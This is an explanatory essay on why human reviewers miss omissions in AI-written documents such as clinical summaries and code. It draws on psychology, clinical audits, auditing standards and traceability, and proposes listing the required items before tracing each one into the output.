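# Designing review so that people check for omissions before they trust an AI output

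## What an omission is, and why a coherent text hides it

AI systems now write many documents that people act on, such as summaries of records and meetings, project plans, and analyses of contracts or data. Usually a person reviews the output first, mostly by reading it and correcting whatever looks wrong. This catches commission errors much better than omissions. A *commission error* is a false, altered or unsupported statement in the output, such as the wrong dose of a drug in a hospital summary. An *omission* is something the output should contain, given its source or purpose, but doesn't, such as a drug left out of that summary. A reviewer reading the summary can see the wrong dose, but nothing in the text shows that a drug is missing.

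Research on AI text has concentrated on invented content rather than omissions. Reiter, in *Dont ignore omissions!*, describes a quick search of the papers from ACL 2025, a large conference on language processing, in which 96 papers mentioned "hallucination", the usual term for invented content, and none mentioned "omission". But Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, consider omissions as harmful as factual errors in sensitive fields. In medicine, omissions may be more harmful. Reiter cites an evaluation of AI recommendations for 100 real medical cases, in which 23% of the cases drew a response that could cause serious harm, and 76% of those responses were omissions.

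### Forty facts, thirty-seven of them present

In an invented example, a patient goes home after a week in hospital, and an AI system writes the summary that the family doctor will work from. The summary should include 40 facts from the hospital record but includes only 37. It omits the patient's penicillin allergy, a blood culture whose result was still pending at discharge, and an instruction to stop taking a blood thinner.

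Now suppose a conscientious reviewer looks up each of the summary's statements in the record. The reviewer finds all 37 facts there, correctly reported, and gives the summary a perfect score. This is *vouching*, which means checking from the output back to the source. Vouching can reveal commission errors, because each statement either has support or lacks it, but even careful vouching cannot reveal omissions, because it starts only from what the output contains. *Tracing* means checking from the source to the output. A reviewer who starts at the allergy entry in the record and looks for it in the summary will discover that it is missing.

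One of the 37 facts makes the omission worse. The summary correctly lists the blood thinner among the medicines the patient took before admission, so a doctor who reads it without the instruction to stop the drug will probably renew the prescription. No statement in the summary is wrong, but the omission affects the doctor much as a false statement would.

The figure of 40 is also the result of a decision. A week in hospital produces far more than 40 recorded facts, and a summary that repeated them all would be useless. Reiter points out that most generated texts are supposed to leave things out, so someone who knows the field has to decide which content the text needs to serve its purpose. Leaving out what the patient had for lunch on Tuesday, for example, does not count as an omission. The 40 facts also differ in importance, so a summary that includes 37 of them is 92.5% complete but may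 still lack the ones that matter most.

All three of these gaps are *source-bounded omissions*, which a reviewer can find by comparing the output with a record, transcript, specification or set of documents. An *open-ended omission* is a missing consideration that no given source lists. If the discharge plan sends the patient home to a fourth-floor flat without a lift, and nobody at the hospital asked about stairs, checking the plan against the record will not reveal the problem. The distinction matters for the design of a review because finding an open-ended omission requires somebody to think of the missing consideration, rather than compare the output with a source.

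A *verification condition* is a check that someone must do and record before a reviewer may approve an output. The hospital might block the release of any summary until a named nurse has compared its allergies with those in the chart and recorded the comparison. The *catch rate* is the share of real omissions, or of outputs containing one, that a review finds. These two versions can differ widely. If one summary has three omissions and the reviewer spots only the missing allergy, the catch rate is 33% when counted by omission and 100% when counted by output.

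The *false-alarm rate* is the share of complete outputs that a check wrongly flags. If a reviewer sends back 5 of 50 complete summaries, the rate is 10%. A catch rate means little without it, because a reviewer that flags most outputs will also flag most of the incomplete ones. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) tested an AI reviewer on lists of acceptable answers, some of which had members missing. In the version where the researchers knew the complete correct list, the reviewer detected about 64% of the omissions, but its false-alarm rate was about 54%, and the two figures were not statistically distinguishable.

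### Why people judge on what is in front of them

Vouching fails as a matter of logic, but the failure would do less damage if readers sensed that a text was incomplete and looked for the rest. Several lines of psychological research suggest that they mostly do not. Hardly any of this research used AI-written text, and most of it measured judgement or learning rather than the detection of omissions, so it is better evidence of the problem's cause than of its size.

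Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, gave 137 students six short legal cases. Some students, the "jurors", read the arguments of both sides. The others read background material alone or with one side's arguments. Everyone estimated how many of 20 jurors had found for the plaintiff. The experimenters repeatedly told the one-sided readers that the jurors had seen more than the readers had, and wrote the arguments so that neither side's case contained new facts or surprises. On average, students estimated 12.3 votes for the plaintiff after reading only the plaintiff's arguments, 9.5 after reading only the defendant's, and 11.3 after reading both.

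The one-sided readers were also slightly more confident. When asked for a range that they were 90% confident contained the true number, they gave ranges 10.4 votes wide, compared with 11.1 for the fully informed readers. Their estimates were no more accurate, and in the plaintiff-only condition they were less accurate. The difference in confidence was about the same size when actors delivered longer arguments on videotape. Brenner and colleagues explain that people feel confident when the information they have is coherent, and one side's story is more coherent than two conflicting ones. If they are right, a text can become more convincing when it omits information that conflicts with the rest.

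Their last experiment is the most useful for designing reviews. Before predicting the vote, half of a new group of students were also asked whether they expected the unseen side's arguments to be weaker or stronger than those they had read. The gap between plaintiff-only and defendant-only estimates fell from 7.1 votes to 2.7. On average, these students rated the unseen arguments as only slightly weaker, so the bias seems to have come from not considering the other side until asked, rather than from a low opinion of it. The result is limited, however, because the students knew exactly what kind of thing was missing, as a lawsuit always has another side, whereas the family doctor has no particular reason to suspect that a blood culture is outstanding.

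*The illusion of information adequacy* (Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher, 2024) reports an experiment on the second situation, in which readers do not know that anything is missing. Its 1,261 participants read about a school whose water supply was drying up and recommended whether it should merge with another school. The control group's article had three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral point. Everyone else read the neutral point and only one set of three arguments. Readers of these one-sided versions rated their information as just as adequate as the control group did, with a difference of 0.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. But compared with the control group, support for merging was 33 percentage points higher among those who read the case for it and 32 points lower among those who read the case against. Readers of the one-sided versions were also more confident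 than the control group, at .71 against .65, although this comparison was exploratory.

The participants could not have known what the experimenters had removed, so their satisfaction was arguably reasonable. Gehlbach and colleagues concede much of this but reply that people are in the same position in ordinary life. Someone reviewing an AI-written hospital summary can check the record, but feeling sufficiently informed won't prompt them to open it, so the review process should. The researchers had also expected people to stick to their first recommendation after reading the missing half. Most individuals did, but overall these groups ended up recommending a merger at about the control group's rate, and their confidence dropped, which is encouraging for review. Minds were presumably easier to change because the topic was fictitious and nobody had a stake in it. Still, the main difficulty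 seems to be getting the missing material in front of people at all.

Consumer researchers call the general pattern *omission neglect*. Mantel, Montag-Smit and colleagues (2022), in *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions*, describe how people either fail to notice that something is missing or assume that the missing part resembles what they can see. They report that expertise helps, because experts know what should be there, and that a cue that something is missing also helps. There is some sign that expertise helps with AI text too. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), all ten experts who assessed AI answers to scholarly questions raised some form of incompleteness without prompting, though this doesn't show how many gaps they missed.

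#### Learning from what is absent

Part of the trouble may be more basic than trust or attention. People and other animals tend to learn more easily from something present than from something absent, which is called the *feature-positive effect*. Jenkins and Sainsbury first observed it in pigeons in 1969. Rassin's *Individual Differences in the Susceptibility to the Feature-Positive Effect* describes the standard human demonstration, a 1980 experiment by Newman, Wolff and Hearst. Participants saw cards bearing several symbols, guessed whether each card was "good", and learned after each guess whether they were right. They needed an average of 17.8 trials to work out the rule when good cards had a triangle, but 62.9 when good cards lacked one.

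The effect also appears when people weigh evidence, which is closer to what a reviewer does. In *Missing the dog that failed to bark in the nighttime*, Cherubini, Rusconi and colleagues (2013) asked students which of two decks a card had come from. Students were told which letters were on the card, which were absent, and how common each letter was in each deck. The problems were balanced so that absent letters were as informative as present ones. In the first study, students solved an average of 1.31 of 2 problems when the present letters pointed to the right deck, and 0.65 of 2 when the absent letters did. In a later study, students were also shown how often each letter was absent, but they did no better on the absent-letter problems.

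It is less clear how strong the tendency is in any one person. Rassin gave 82 students ten similar puzzles, five that depended on a symbol being present and five on one being absent. On average, they solved 2.93 of the first kind and 2.52 of the second. Only 40% showed the effect, and 20% showed the reverse. His puzzles showed all ten arrangements on a single page with no time limit, while the 1980 participants had to remember earlier cards. That may explain some of the difference, and if so, it is a modest reason to put source and output side by side.

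*Metacognitive asymmetries in visual perception* offers a plausible reason for the asymmetry. The senses register what is there, but to judge that something is absent, a person has to assume that they would have noticed it if it were present, which is a judgement about their own perception. A reviewer who finds the hospital summary complete makes a similar assumption, that they would have noticed a missing allergy. AI reviewers have a similar weakness. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), they were far better at telling clean clinical notes from notes with added or altered content than from notes with omissions.

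Asking directly about absence seems to help. In *Making Absence Visible*, Ben Shoshan, Lanir and colleagues (2026) showed 100 people bar charts in which one country or region lacked categories that the comparison cases had. When people were asked how it compared, 31% to 50% of their answers mentioned something absent, depending on the comparison shown. When they were asked what they would have expected to see but didn't, 88% to 91% did. The increase probably overstates the benefit, because the second question always came after the first, on charts people had already studied, and because an AI model scored the answers for any expression of absence, which the second question more or less prompts. The result also may not carry over to text, since each missing bar in these charts sat next to the comparison cases' bars.

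#### Smooth prose as a sign of truth

Written text also has a fluency that charts mostly lack, and this can hide an omission. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft synthesis of about 50 papers, report that people often take the fluency, length and speed of AI output as signs of accuracy, partly because proper checking takes effort. A missing fact need not affect any of the three, and the hospital summary reads as smoothly with 37 facts as with 40. An obvious gap, such as a heading with nothing under it, prompts a question, but *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* warns that small omissions could do as much harm as large ones because the answer appears sufficiently informative.

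### Automation bias, cognitive forcing and the question they raise

When the author is a machine, readers are also prone to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence themselves. Aviation researchers described it first, according to Sánchez (2026) in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis. The bias can occur when a machine fails to flag something as well as when it gives bad advice. In one small study that Sánchez discusses, ten breast-screening readers found a median of 71% of certain cancers unaided and 39% when working with an AI system that had failed to flag them. That study involved images rather than text. Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent language makes the bias worse, but none of the studies in the review tested this directly, so it remains an inference that smooth prose leads readers to miss omissions.

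One proposed remedy is *cognitive forcing*, which uses an interface or procedure to make a person think through a step before going on. A form might require the doctor to write down the patient's known allergies before the AI summary opens. Passi and colleagues list such devices among the main strategies against over-reliance on AI, but warn that these strategies can backfire and need testing where people will use them. The extra question about the unseen side of a lawsuit worked in much the same way. Its timing mattered to the design because students answered it before they committed to a number.

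None of this shows whether the same approach works for a reviewer who has a finished, plausible document and a queue of others waiting. A study would have to test whether a required check helps reviewers find more omissions than ordinary reading does, if they make it before they come to trust the output. It would have to compare the two on outputs with known omissions and count false alarms as well as catches, since reviewers who have to look for gaps may also start reporting ones that are not there.

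## How often reviewers miss omissions in AI output

A required check is worth the time only if it finds omissions that reviewers would miss in ordinary reading. Designers therefore need to know how many omissions AI output contains and how many of them reviewers already catch. Medicine has the most evidence on both, because clinicians already sign large numbers of AI-drafted notes. But few studies of review count omissions separately from other errors.

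### How common omissions are

An *AI scribe* is software that listens to a medical consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the clinician then checks and signs. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and got 565 notes. An AI model searched every note twelve times. Eleven of the searches each looked for a particular known kind of failure, and the other looked for anything else. The model proposed 13,678 possible failures and then set aside the less important ones. Two AI models from different companies tried to refute each of the remaining 5,898, and a third settled their disagreements. The 618 findings that survived came from 177 notes, so 31.3% of the notes had at least one verified failure of some kind.

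Omissions made up 143 of the 618 findings (23.1%), and 15.4% of the notes had at least one. In one consultation, the clinician asked about allergies and the patient answered, but the note recorded a new prescription without any allergy status. One of the three products often left out the diagnosis. When a clinician told a patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, the note included the resulting advice but didn't mention gastroenteritis.

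Omissions make up a much larger share of errors in other audits of AI-written notes, between 54% and 86% in those that Fox and colleagues compare with their own. In one audit, the share was 54% for one product and 83% for another, so some of the spread may reflect real differences between products. But much of it could also come from how strictly each auditor counted. To test this, Fox and colleagues had one of their AI reviewers judge a sample of candidate failures under a lenient instruction instead of the strict one. The share it accepted as failures rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained a verified failure, depending on the standard.

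For planning a review, the share of notes with an omission is more useful than the share of errors that are omissions. If omissions are 86% of errors, a reviewer still doesn't know whether to expect one in every note or one in every fifty. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians rated 356 AI drafts and reported accidental omissions in 18% of them and hallucinations in 11.5%. They considered few of the omissions dangerous, giving only 7 of the 64 drafts with omissions a 4 or 5 on a five-point severity scale.

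Both figures are probably too low. The physicians could report only the omissions they noticed, and the census relied on AI to propose candidates, though AI reviewers are worse at finding omissions than additions. For the census, a physician among the authors and an independent clinician also judged 33 verified findings between them, mixed with 13 candidates that the AI panel had rejected. They upheld 32 of the 33 verified findings, but also judged all 13 rejected candidates to be genuine. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that this could mean either that nearly all the flags were correct or that the clinicians accepted whatever flag they were asked to check.

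Summaries of existing records show a similar pattern. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians wrote comments on 147 AI summaries of patients' charts. They mentioned missing information 46 times and hallucinated or erroneous information 5 times. One physician pointed out that a summary left out a patient's assessment for a kidney transplant, although one of the summarised notes mentioned it. Some physicians rated a summary positively overall but were more critical in their written comments, which is a reason not to rely on a simple thumbs-up.

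The tool in that study used the original GPT-4 from March 2023, which could handle only 8,192 tokens, or roughly 6,000 words, including the summary. Another 27 comments concerned technical limits of this kind. Newer models can read far more, so these figures are weak evidence of how often current summaries are incomplete. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams et al., 2025), another evaluation of GPT-4, reported omissions of relevant information in 47% of 100 summaries and hallucinations in 42%, so omissions don't always far outnumber hallucinations.

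People also leave things out. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an audit of 50 AI drafts that found six omissions and one confabulation (an invented splint and dressing). For the six cases with omissions, the researchers also checked notes that six physicians had written by hand, and 21 of these 36 notes lacked the same item as the AI draft. The researchers take this as a sign that the items were not critical to safety, which may be right. It is also a problem for review, because a physician who would have left something out of their own note is unlikely to notice that the AI left it out.

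### Whether omissions are harder to catch

In a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 simulated patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that they could edit before sending. Four of the drafts had problems, including factual errors and harmful omissions. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a digest of the study, at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed the problem in each flawed draft. On average, a physician missed 66.6% of the flawed drafts, and only one corrected all four. Yet 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

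Based on these figures, physicians must have caught the problem in each of the four flawed drafts at nearly the same rate, about one in three, whether it was an omission or a factual error. Twenty physicians reviewing four drafts makes 80 reviews. If exactly 13 physicians had missed each problem, the overall miss rate would have been 65%. The reported average of 66.6% allows for only one or two more misses across all 80 reviews.

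A factual error appears on the page and an omission does not, but this makes the error easier to catch only if the reviewer checks the statement. A physician who reads a plausible reply and sends it without opening the patient's record will miss a wrong statement about the record just as easily as a missing one. Vouching, which means looking up each statement in the record, is better for catching wrong statements than tracing, which means going through the record to see what the reply left out. That advantage doesn't help a reviewer who does neither.

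Four drafts are too few to settle the matter, because the results depend so much on the particular problem in each. The replies were also short, and an experienced physician has a good idea of what an answer to a patient should include. Omissions may be harder to catch in a summary of a week in hospital, because the source is long and the reviewer may not know what is in it. *For the record*, a review of research on AI documentation in dentistry and wider healthcare, considers omissions potentially harder to identify. The same review reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Reviewers may have done so well partly because a misheard word often makes a sentence look strange.

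A reasonable working assumption is that ordinary review of short, fluent AI text catches about a third of serious problems, and that omissions are at least as hard to catch as factual errors. The one-third estimate is based on one small simulation, and the assumption about omissions is a cautious reading of evidence that shows no clear difference in difficulty.

### Where checking breaks down

The physicians' results don't explain why they missed problems. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) recorded what reviewers did at each step. In the study, 36 people with at least basic Python programming skills each completed six short tasks with an AI coding agent that wrote its code directly into the file.

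Two of each person's six programs were correct. Two had a *blatant defect*, which made an automatic check fail and produced a comment explaining the problem. The other two had a *silent defect*, which made the program break a written requirement or fail in an unusual case but still pass the check. Participants knew that the check covered only basic functions. They could reread the requirements, inspect the code, run it on their own examples, or ask the agent questions.

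In the first round of three tasks, participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects (27.8%). After seeing how their first three programs had done, they fixed 18 of 35 (51.4%) in the second round.

One task shows why passing a check was weak evidence. The program had to add up each gym member's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this. A participant could expose the defect by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero. But to think of that test, the participant had to go back to the requirements and ask how the code handled refunds.

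Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got with each silent defect:

| Stage reached | Round 1 (36 defects) | Round 2 (35 defects) |
|---|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the automatic check | 33 | 32 |
| Checked something relevant to the requirements | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed it, by any route | 10 | 18 |

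Nearly all participants did some checking, but in 23 of the 71 cases it was generic, such as rerunning an existing example or asking the agent to check its own code without saying what to look for. In another five cases, participants tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect, and in six they relied on the automatic check alone. These 34 cases account for most of the 43 failures. When participants did produce evidence that revealed the defect, they recognised the defect 30 times out of 35.

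The study's most useful result for designing a review is that most failures happened when people chose what to check. They were fairly good at seeing a problem once they had evidence of it, although in five cases participants had the revealing output in front of them and misread it. An instruction to test what happens to refunds would have exposed the defect, while an instruction to "review carefully" would probably have produced more generic checking.

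The second round supports the same conclusion. Participants were no more likely to do extra checking than in the first, but more of their checks concerned the requirements, and they recognised more defects. They may simply have learned how the tasks worked. They also had reason to be suspicious by then, and one said that failing a task had made them suspect a trap in the questions. The 27.8% from the first round is therefore closer to what an unsuspecting reviewer would catch, although even in that round participants knew they were in a study.

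#### Omitted requirements among the defects

Dissanayake and colleagues don't sort their silent defects into omissions and commission errors, and in code the difference is often unclear. Three of the six come closest to omitted requirements. The billing program never subtracts refunds. The equipment program should report each machine's latest status, and the waitlist program should keep each member's earliest request, but both keep whichever entry comes first in the input without comparing the times. The other three programs include the required step but do it incorrectly, for example by merging two gym classes when one ends exactly as the other begins.

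On this rough sorting, participants fixed 18 of 35 omissions and 10 of 36 commission errors. (The fractions for the two rounds happen to be the same, but the groups are different.) This doesn't show that omissions are easier to catch, because there are only three tasks of each kind, the catch rates for single tasks ranged from 8% to 75%, and another reader might classify some tasks differently. But it also doesn't support the idea that omissions are always harder to catch.

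Reviewers can also run code, which they can't do with most AI output. If they run the billing program on the right example, a missing step produces a visibly wrong balance. A reviewer checking a hospital summary for a missing allergy has to rely on tracing.

#### Confidence and the effect of a visible failure

After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their program met all the requirements. For 34 of the 43 silent defects they failed to fix, they gave a 4 or a 5. They were hardly more confident when they had succeeded, with first-round averages of 4.30 for fixed defects and 4.12 for the others. Seeing their results between the rounds did not noticeably improve how well their confidence matched their success. Asking reviewers whether they are sure before they approve an output would therefore do little to separate good reviews from bad ones.

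Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more informative, averaging 4.14 for defects they fixed and 3.49 for those they didn't. The ratings were useful mainly for comparing one person's tasks with each other, because people who generally gave higher ratings did not necessarily check more. Participants also spent much longer on tasks in which they fixed the defect (10.8 minutes, against 5.8 when they didn't), though part of that time presumably went into the repair.

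More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The beginner and advanced groups had only six and seven people, respectively, but the pattern fits the earlier evidence that expertise helps.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. When a silent defect came directly after a blatant one, participants fixed 12 of 24 (50%). When one correct program came in between, they fixed 1 of 11 (9.1%). The drop remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for task difficulty, but they call the result suggestive, and only six people contributed to the second figure. If the effect is real, review can't rely on people remembering the last bad output. A doctor who finds a serious gap in one summary may check the next one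 closely, find it complete, and go back to skimming.

### Why edit counts mislead

Organisations rarely know how many problems their reviewers miss, so they may look at how much reviewers change instead. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a randomised trial in a paediatric emergency department that shows how this approach can go wrong. The researchers compared 59 conventionally prepared discharge documents with 58 that an AI model drafted and clinicians reviewed.

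Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 AI drafts (83%). They removed 18 of 22 additions that the chart did not support, but corrected only 6 of 22 wrongly expanded abbreviations. Such an error could turn "RTA", meaning a road traffic accident, into renal tubular acidosis, a kidney disorder. None of the 117 final records had a discrepancy that the researchers rated as seriously consequential.

All 44 of these were commission errors, so the trial didn't measure a catch rate for omissions. Even within this one kind of error, the same reviewers caught 82% of unsupported additions but only 27% of wrong expansions in the same drafts. Yesil suggests that reviewers missed the wrong expansions because they were plausible. If so, reviewers might also miss an omission that leaves the text plausible, though the trial didn't test this.

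Clinicians also edit AI drafts for reasons other than correcting errors. According to *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, they often turn paragraphs into lists, move information to another section or cut repeated text. A log that counts changed words will show substantial editing in these cases even if the clinician never checks whether a drug is missing.

A small number of edits is weak evidence that an AI output is accurate. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* describes a pilot covering 100 hospital admissions. Residents (doctors in training) edited a smaller share of the AI-written summaries than of the physician-written ones, but senior physicians then found more inaccuracies in the AI-written summaries. Someone judging the tool by edits alone would have concluded that its summaries were better. The inaccuracies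 were errors in general, not omissions specifically.

The problem is worse for omissions, because an omission that nobody notices leaves no trace in an edit log. To find out what reviewers missed, someone has to compare the approved text with its source, or deliberately remove content from the draft before review and check whether reviewers notice.

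## Listing what must be present, then tracing it into the output

A reviewer can also compare the text with its source before approval, when a missing allergy is still easy to add. The reviewer first makes an *expectation list*, which is a list of what the output must contain, made without looking at the output. The procedure has five steps:

1. Keep the output closed.
2. Go through the source and list the items that the output must contain, noting where each one is in the source.
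3. Grade each item by the harm that losing it could do.
4. Open the output and make one *closed check* per item, which means answering "present", "partly present" or "absent" for that item alone. Note where in the output it appears.
5. Add whatever is missing, and only then read the output for accuracy and style.

Reviewers write the list before opening the output because reading a coherent summary first may shape their sense of what matters. A list written afterwards would probably resemble the summary and share its gaps. In step 4, reviewers note where each item appears so that they have to find it rather than rely on a memory of having seen something similar.

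The accuracy check comes last partly because the reviewer's own additions can be wrong too, and partly because a reviewer who starts by correcting sentences may run out of time to look for omissions. It is still necessary, because tracing 40 facts into a summary won't reveal a 41st that the AI invented.

### Why auditors start from the invoice

Financial auditors have to deal with both kinds of error, since a company's accounts may include debts that don't exist or leave out debts that do. *AS 1105*, a standard from the PCAOB, the US regulator of public company audits, treats these as separate claims by the company's managers. The "existence or occurrence" claim is that the recorded items are real, and the "completeness" claim is that the financial statements include every transaction and account that they should.

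Suppose a company owes a supplier $8,000, but nobody has entered the invoice in the ledger. An auditor who checks every debt in the ledger against its invoice will find nothing wrong. To find the missing debt, the auditor has to start from the invoices and look for each one in the ledger.

PCAOB's *AS 2315*, a standard on sampling, gives a similar example about money that customers owe a company. An auditor can ask customers to confirm the recorded sums, but can't rely on their answers to reveal unrecorded ones. A larger sample doesn't help, since an auditor can examine every recorded item and still miss the problem if the procedure doesn't suit the purpose. Likewise, the reviewer who confirmed all 37 facts in the hospital summary could still have missed what it left out.

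Even trained auditors sometimes test for completeness in the wrong direction. In guidance from its audit monitoring, ACCA, a professional body for accountants, describes auditors who checked a company's recorded debts to suppliers against invoices instead of looking for unrecorded debts. It suggests examining payments and invoices dated after the accounting period ends, since a bill paid in January may reveal a debt missing from December's accounts. If auditors can confuse the two tests, a reviewer of AI text probably needs a more specific instruction than "check it against the record".

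### Requirements traceability in engineering

Engineers have a similar problem when a product must meet hundreds of written requirements. *Requirements traceability* means linking each requirement to its origin and to the parts of the product that fulfil and test it, so that engineers can follow the links in either direction. Standards for safety-critical software in aircraft, cars, railways and medical devices call for it, according to *Continuous Assessment of Software Traceability* (Rempel, 2016).

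*Coverage analysis* is the part most useful for finding omissions. Engineers look for a test that covers each requirement, and a requirement without one leaves an empty cell in the table. In the experiment with AI coding agents, many participants never thought to test what the gym billing program did with refunds. A coverage table would have had a row for refunds, and filling it in would have required a test.

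In AI products, "traceability" can mean something other than tracing required items into the output. *The Verification Bottleneck*, an article from the American Medical Writers Association (AMWA), uses "source traceability" for the ability to see which input informed a given statement. Links from statements to their inputs support vouching. The hospital summary could have a correct link for each of its 37 facts, and none would lead the reviewer to the missing allergy. AMWA adds that somebody still has to verify that the AI used the right source and drew the right conclusion from it.

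Engineers don't always do traceability well, even when regulators expect it. Rempel describes an analysis of submissions to the US Food and Drug Administration for medical device approval. All the applicants tried to follow the agency's traceability guidance, but almost all the submissions had serious deficiencies, such as missing or redundant links. Project teams often add the links as an afterthought, and their mistakes often go undetected. Hey and Frattini (2026), in *How Requirements Quality Makes (or Breaks) Traceability Link Recovery*, also describe making links by hand as cumbersome and error-prone. A reviewer who decides to approve a summary and then fills in the table could easily produce a table with similar deficiencies.

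Some experimental evidence suggests that the links are useful. In *Do developers benefit from requirements traceability*, 71 people worked on real maintenance tasks from two software projects, with traceability for half of the tasks. With it, they were 24% faster on average and produced 50% more correct solutions. But the tasks involved changing existing software, so the experiment did not measure whether people miss fewer requirements. An organisation that adopts list-and-trace will need to measure what share of omissions its own reviewers catch.

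### The hospital summary in five steps

In the invented example, a ward doctor reviews the summary before it goes to the family doctor. Before opening the summary, the ward doctor goes through the allergy entry, drug chart, test results, specialists' notes and discharge orders, and lists the 40 facts that the family doctor will need.

The ward doctor gives an item grade A if losing it could cause serious harm before anyone noticed, B if it could delay or complicate care, and C if it would mostly be an inconvenience. There are 12 items with grade A, 16 with B and 12 with C. The doctor then opens the summary and makes the 40 checks. Seven of the completed rows might look like this:

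| Item | Place in the record | Grade | In the summary? | Place in the summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main diagnosis is pneumonia | Ward note, day 1 | A | Present | First sentence |
| Allergic to penicillin | Allergy entry | A | Absent | |
| Stop the blood thinner | Discharge orders | A | Absent | Drug named under "Medicines before admission", with no instruction |
| Take the antibiotic for four more days | Drug chart | A | Present | "Medicines at discharge" |
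| Blood culture result still pending | Test results, day 5 | B | Absent | |
| Repeat chest X-ray in six weeks | Discharge orders | B | Present | "Follow-up" |
| Walks with a stick | Physiotherapy note | C | Present | Last paragraph |

If the third item had only said "blood thinner", the doctor would have found the drug among the medicines taken before admission and marked it present. Each item should therefore state what the reader needs to learn instead of naming a topic.

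The doctor adds the three missing facts and reads the whole summary against the record, including the new sentences. If it takes 30 seconds to find and write down each item, 3 seconds to grade it and 15 seconds to look for it in the summary, the first four steps take 32 minutes. Another 8 minutes for the final reading brings the total to 40. These times are assumptions, and a hospital should time a few real reviews before planning around them.

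### Checking only the 12 gravest items

Forty minutes is a long time to spend on one summary, so the doctor might check only the 12 items with grade A. The saving depends on whether the doctor still lists the other 28:

| Step | List 40, check 40 | List 40, check 12 | List 12, check 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw up the list | 20 min | 20 min | 6 min |
| Grade the items | 2 min | 2 min | 1 min |
| Check them in the summary | 10 min | 3 min | 3 min |
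| Read for accuracy and style | 8 min | 8 min | 8 min |
| Total | 40 min | 33 min | 18 min |
| Omissions found | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

On these assumptions, the doctor saves little time by making the full list and then checking only part of it, since the other 28 checks take 7 minutes. Listing only 12 items cuts the total time by more than half. But to do that, the doctor has to go straight to the parts of the record where grave items usually are, such as the drug chart, and may miss one in a physiotherapist's note. The figures in the last column apply only if the doctor misses none.

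Both shorter versions omit the pending blood culture because of its grade. The patient no longer has a fever, so the doctor expects the culture to be negative and gives it a B. But the grade should reflect the harm of omitting the item, and if the culture is positive, the family doctor may not find out in time. Giving every pending result an A would avoid this mistake, but it would also lengthen the list of grave items.

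Even if the summary had contained all 12 grave items, the doctor would have learned nothing reliable about the other 28. The PCAOB similarly allows auditors to select items that are important or especially prone to error, but they can't project the results to the whole population.

The doctor could also check a random 7 of those 28, which would take just under two minutes. The sample would have only a one-in-four chance of including the blood culture, so this is a poor way to find the omission in this summary. Random checks are more useful over many summaries, where they can show how often the lower-graded items go missing.

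### How long the list should be, and who should make it

A good test for including an item is whether the reader might act differently without it. The family doctor might prescribe penicillin without the allergy entry, but would do nothing differently without the patient's temperature on Tuesday morning. If the list includes every recorded fact, the reviewer will spend most of their time on items the summary was right to leave out, and will probably raise false alarms about some of them.

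A reviewer can also make the list too short by basing it on how much the output contains. ACCA describes auditors who treated an account as low risk because the recorded sum was small, without considering what might be missing from it. If the "Follow-up" section of a summary has only one line, the patient may need little follow-up, or the AI may have left most of it out. ACCA also warns auditors against dismissing items one at a time as too small to matter without considering their combined effect. One missing C-grade item may be harmless, but a summary missing eight may leave the family doctor with little idea of how the patient is managing at home.

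The list limits what the reviewer can find. If it includes 36 of the 40 necessary facts, and the reviewer notices 95% of the omissions among listed facts, the reviewer will catch about 86% of all omissions on average (0.90 × 0.95). This assumes that the AI is no more likely to omit unlisted facts than listed ones, which is probably optimistic, because both the reviewer and the AI can easily overlook a fact deep in a long note.

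The best person to make the list would know both the case and what the reader needs, but few people know both. The ward doctor knows why a drug was stopped but may not realise that the family doctor needs the reason. The family doctor can say which kinds of information are useful but can't list facts from a record they haven't seen. Family doctors could therefore specify the kinds of items, and ward staff could fill in the particulars from each patient's record. Hospitals can then reuse the kinds of items as a standing checklist.

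Whoever makes the list should work independently of the AI that wrote the output. In auditing, the PCAOB considers evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company more reliable than evidence only from inside it, and doesn't accept answers from company staff as sufficient on their own. An AI system's answer about whether its own summary is complete is weak evidence for much the same reason. A different model could make the list and run the checks, but it may overlook the same things. People may too. For example, emergency physicians' own notes often lacked the items missing from AI drafts.

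The strongest practical objection is that someone who reads the whole record and lists 40 facts has done much of the work of writing the summary. AMWA reports that Joshua Kim raised a similar concern in a 2026 conference session on AI drafts of regulatory documents. He argued that most of AI's efficiency gains are currently lost in the review after drafting. People who write a long clinical report learn its data as they write, but a reviewer of an AI draft has to reconstruct that context.

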